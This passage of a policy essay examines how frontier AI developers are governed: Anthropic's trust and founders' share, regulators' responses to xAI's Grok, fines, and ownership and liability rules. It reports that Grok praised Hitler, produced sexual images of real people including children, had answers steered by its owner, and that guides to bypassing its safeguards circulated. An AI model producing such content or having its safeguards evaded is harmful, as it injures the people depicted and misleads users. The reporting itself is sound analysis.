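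The founders' share can also protect the trust. A private company can choose its investors, but once its shares are listed, anyone can buy them. Without Class F, investors who wanted faster growth could buy most of the Class A stock, elect three hostile directors and campaign to end the trust's powers. Class F makes this impossible, but only as long as most of the founders support the trust.

### Is the trust powerless?

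The sharpest early criticism was that the trust might be powerless. AI Lab Watch argued that outsiders could not assess it without knowing how large a majority could overrule it, who held the voting shares and what the trust agreement contained. Another worry was a provision that let the company and groups of large, long-term shareholders enforce the trust, which sounded like a simple way for shareholders to take it over.

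The blog later softened two of these criticisms. Someone independent of Anthropic had explained that the enforcement provision was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. After further research into who owned the shares, the blog also tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable". That judgement came two years before the founders received Class F, so it is weak evidence about the thresholds now.

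The enforcement provision is also weak against trustees who let the founders do whatever they want, because the company and its large shareholders, who would be entitled to sue, might have benefited from the neglect.

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University quoted by ABC News, thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether competition, including from Chinese models, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their safeguards. Other experts say Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A trustee who opposed a profitable release would therefore have to argue about a broad purpose with no agreed measure of success.

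The trust can replace most of the board, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. It could have used that power during at least part of 2026, and the founders would have needed time and other people's votes to stop it. The trust can act against the founders once, in an emergency, but it may lose that power if the employees side with the founders.

The trust and the founders are not known to have disagreed in public. The trust has not publicly forced Anthropic to delay a model, removed a director over safety or tried to replace Amodei. The trustees may have changed decisions through private advice, which is one of their main functions. They and the founders may also simply agree, since Anthropic chose the first trustees for their understanding of AI's risks and its founders say they share those concerns.

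The founders and the trust might have been expected to disagree about creating Class F, because it gave the founders more power to overrule the trust. When Anthropic sought its shareholders' approval for the change in September 2026, the trust had left its fourth board seat empty for about four months. The trustees, who have not publicly explained their position, may have supported the change as a defence against outside investors, or negotiated terms such as the employees' vote in return.

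## Grok and the regulators

Government regulation matters most at SpaceX, where neither the directors nor the minority shareholders can restrain Elon Musk. Authorities in several countries have acted against its chatbot, Grok, and these cases provide some evidence of what regulators can change and how long that takes.

### Musk's complaints about Grok

In May 2025, while answering unrelated questions, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The company then started publishing the prompt.

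The following month Grok told a user that political violence in the United States had come more from the right than the left. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Outsiders could see the instruction because the prompt was now public. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI removed the instruction. The company later apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours.

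The New York Times tested several versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer in the morning, and the next day Grok named low birth rates. Nobody outside xAI knows exactly what its staff did, but the timing suggests that the owner's opinion could change an answer within a day.

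Regulators could do little about Grok's political slant. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, but a politically slanted chatbot is legal in most democracies. A law against slanted answers would also be dangerous, because officials would decide which answers were slanted. Regulators had a much stronger case once Grok was producing sexual images of real people, including children.

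### The image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

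Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Between those dates, Grok limited image editing to paying subscribers (The Markup, *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints*, 2026). By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had put measures in place to stop Grok's account on X from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned Grok (Reuters, 2026).

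X changed the product within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, before any regulator had ruled against it. The investigations, bans and public anger came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

After the changes, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly.

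| Authority | Action in 2026 | Target | Position at the latest public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Investigation, 12 January | X | No findings; narrowed in October |
| California's attorney general | Order to stop, 16 January | xAI | Investigation continuing in February |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | X | Undecided in December |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Investigation, 3 February | X and xAI | No view reached in February |
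| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Inquiry, 17 February | X | Just opened |
| Paris prosecutor | Judicial investigation, 7 May | X, xAI, Musk and a former X chief executive | Prosecutor still pursuing Musk in August |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | SpaceX | Just filed |

None of these cases is publicly known to have led to a fine by early December. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including its account verification ticks (Politis' *'X' Rated*).

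### Why the cases are slow

Before Ofcom can impose a penalty, it must gather evidence, publish a provisional decision and let the company respond. Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

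The European Commission may take even longer. On 3 December it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). At that pace, it would announce preliminary findings about Grok in the second half of 2028.

An AI developer can also fall outside a law's scope. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group, but someone who uses Grok's separate app deals only with the chatbot, so Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The UK's privacy regulator can examine more of the developer's work, because data protection law applies to how a company builds a model as well as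 to what people post. Its investigation covers Grok's design and safeguards (ICO (2026)).

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X published three annual reports under this rule without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in them because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. The argument is persuasive, since people used Grok by replying to posts on X. If the Commission rejects this argument, a platform could keep a risky chatbot out of its reports by treating it as a separate product.

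Governments changed the law before they finished their investigations. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create such intimate images or ask for them, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

The US cases rest on different laws. Virginia's lawsuit accuses SpaceX of failing to prevent the images while promoting X and Grok as safe (Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). According to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026), the two states' lawsuits are the first by any state against the company over Grok. SpaceX replied that the users had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards (Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026)). That defence is stronger for the period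 after January than for the period before it, when a short request was often enough to produce the images.

### What a fine would cost SpaceX

SpaceX, including xAI and X, had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*). The table applies each law's maximum fine to that revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
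| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $560 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1.12 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1.87 billion |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

The European and British figures could be much lower if a regulator counted only the revenue of the subsidiary that runs the service.

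A $560 million fine is large for a corporate penalty, but small compared with what Musk spends on AI. Bloomberg reported that xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would lose $5.8 billion in a year, about ten times the fine. xAI used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, so the fine would equal about 20 days of spending.

SpaceX told investors before its listing that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic. Investors still bought about $75 billion of its shares.

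The company pays the fine, so the cost falls on all its shareholders. Musk held about 46% of SpaceX's equity at the listing, so his share of a $560 million fine would be about $260 million. The other shareholders would bear the remaining $300 million, although they could not have prevented the violation. A risky feature that added $1 billion to profits would still be profitable to release even if SpaceX were certain to receive the maximum fine under the AI Act.

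### Powers to stop a model

An order to withdraw a product is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, require their developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Musk's shareholder votes cannot block such an order, and a company cannot pay to avoid it. SpaceX could challenge it in the EU's courts, or leave the European market and lose its customers there.

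These powers apply to models offered in the EU. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep a new version of Grok from European users, but it probably could not stop SpaceX from training it in the United States or using it internally. The Commission is not known to have restricted any model.

The main US state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits in 2028.

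SpaceX earned $1 million about every 28 minutes in 2025, so the fines alone would hardly deter it. The published frameworks may deter it more, because a state attorney general can compare the company's conduct with a specific promise. None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before a release. State officials obtained closer supervision of OpenAI only because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring.

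California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also began building an AI oversight unit while his office investigated xAI (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The unit could ease the shortage of technical staff that makes it hard for a state to check a developer's claims.

Three proposals in Congress (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None was law in early December 2026.

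Any of these proposals could let a regulator overrule Musk on a particular model. But their main provisions apply to companies and models and include no test of who may control a developer. If the regulator blocked one release, the same owner would still choose the directors, the safety budget and the next model.

### Rules for the owner

The Paris prosecutor is pursuing Musk personally. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April 2026, and in May the prosecutor asked judges to place him and his companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). In French law, formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for this step in August.

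In a criminal case, an owner can face a penalty that the company cannot bear for him. But prosecutors have to prove that he personally committed a crime, which is difficult when hundreds of employees work on a model and the owner's instructions are private.

Banking regulators can judge an owner before anything goes wrong. Under the US Change in Bank Control Act, anyone seeking control of a bank must normally give the regulator 60 days' notice. The regulator can block the acquisition because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity. Holding 25% of the votes counts as control, and regulators often presume control at 10%. In the European Union, a buyer needs approval to acquire 10% of a bank's capital or votes and must have a good reputation. People often call these "fit and proper" tests, though the phrase strictly refers to the similar test for a bank's directors and senior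 managers.

EU supervisors can also suspend the votes of a bank's existing owner if the owner's influence is likely to harm the sound management of the bank. The owner keeps the shares and the profits. If a regulator could suspend the controlling owner's votes at SpaceX, the people who now hold 18% of the votes would choose the board.

The case of Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, shows how such a test works against a powerful owner. His holding company, Fininvest, owned about 30% of the financial group Mediolanum. After a conviction for tax fraud in 2013, he no longer met the reputation requirement, and in 2014 the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest to sell everything above 9.99%. An Italian court cancelled the order in 2016. The European Central Bank then refused to approve the stake, but in 2024, a year after Berlusconi died, the EU's Court of Justice annulled that refusal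 on the grounds that Fininvest had not acquired anything new.

Among AI developers, a test that applied only to purchases would also miss Musk and Zuckerberg, who founded their companies and did not buy control of them. A supervisor can withdraw a bank's licence to operate, but an AI developer does not need such a licence. There is some agreement about what makes a person unfit to own a bank, such as fraud or hidden debts, but it is much less clear what would make someone unfit to control a frontier AI developer. A record of ignoring safety rules would be relevant, but most of those rules are new.

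The US government took a different approach to U.S. Steel, receiving a golden share as a condition of approving the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. The share has no economic value, but U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. The government can also appoint one director. President Trump exercises the consent rights while he is in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

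In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop supplying steel slabs to its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, objected and reportedly said that the government would use its golden share. The company's sole shareholder could not overrule him, and U.S. Steel dropped the plan.

A golden share in an AI developer could similarly require the government's consent before the company released a model's weights or moved them abroad. Nippon Steel accepted the terms because the government could otherwise have blocked a foreign takeover on national security grounds. The government has no such power over an American founder who already controls the company, although it could seek similar terms in return for a large contract or loan.

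No prominent proposal would apply either model directly to AI developers. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, but their plan focused on the company and its practices. The golden share that Seger and colleagues suggested would belong to a trust governed by members of the public, not to the government.

### Strine's case for outside rules

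Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware and earlier the head of its Court of Chancery, spent much of his career applying the duties that directors and controlling owners owe shareholders. Yet *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) begins with regulation from outside the company. Strine doesn't explicitly rank regulation above corporate governance, but his reasoning implies that no internal structure can replace it.

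His main evidence is the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Companies sold these products for years and never fully compensated the people they harmed, while shareholders often made back more than they had invested. Competition makes restraint harder, because a careful company can lose business to a careless one. Strict rules let companies compete by making better products instead of taking more risks. This applies to a founder-controlled developer as much as to one with ordinary shareholders, since both have competitors.

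Strine would start with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its AI causes even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. Companies might later earn a defence by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. In the earlier example of a release that earns $500 million and causes $2 billion of damage, the developer gained $400 million because its victims recovered only $100 million. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $1.5 billion.

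He also wants liability to pass up the chain of ownership. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent would be liable, and so on up to a company with enough money and human managers. If even the company at the top could not pay, its individual investors would be liable. This comes close to a rule on owners, but it would seldom affect Musk, because SpaceX could pay for most harms itself. He would be liable only after a disaster too large for SpaceX to cover, and money might then be of little use to the victims.

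He is also concerned that companies spend money to weaken the rules meant to restrain them, and he proposes requiring a supermajority of shareholders to approve any corporate political spending. This would do little at SpaceX, where Musk has about 82% of the votes. It also would not affect Musk's personal political spending, which exceeded $250 million in the 2024 US elections.

Political pressure can also come from another government. Vice President JD Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage" (The Record), and Vergnolle warns that US pressure could affect how firmly the Commission enforces its rules against X.

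### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government is a customer of AI developers as well as a possible regulator. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

Hegseth's department was soon in a dispute with Anthropic, whose models it already used on classified networks. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

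The Pentagon could reasonably argue that a private company should not set military policy, and it was free to buy from someone else, but the measures it took against Anthropic went well beyond changing suppliers. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered that case. The same month, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

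The dispute shows a serious risk in having the government approve the owners of AI developers. Officials with the power to declare an owner unfit might have used it against Anthropic's founders for keeping a safeguard, rather than against an owner who had removed one. An independent agency, a short list of legal grounds for refusal and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would offer less protection, because a company that had agreed to seek the president's consent would probably find it much harder to challenge a refusal in court.
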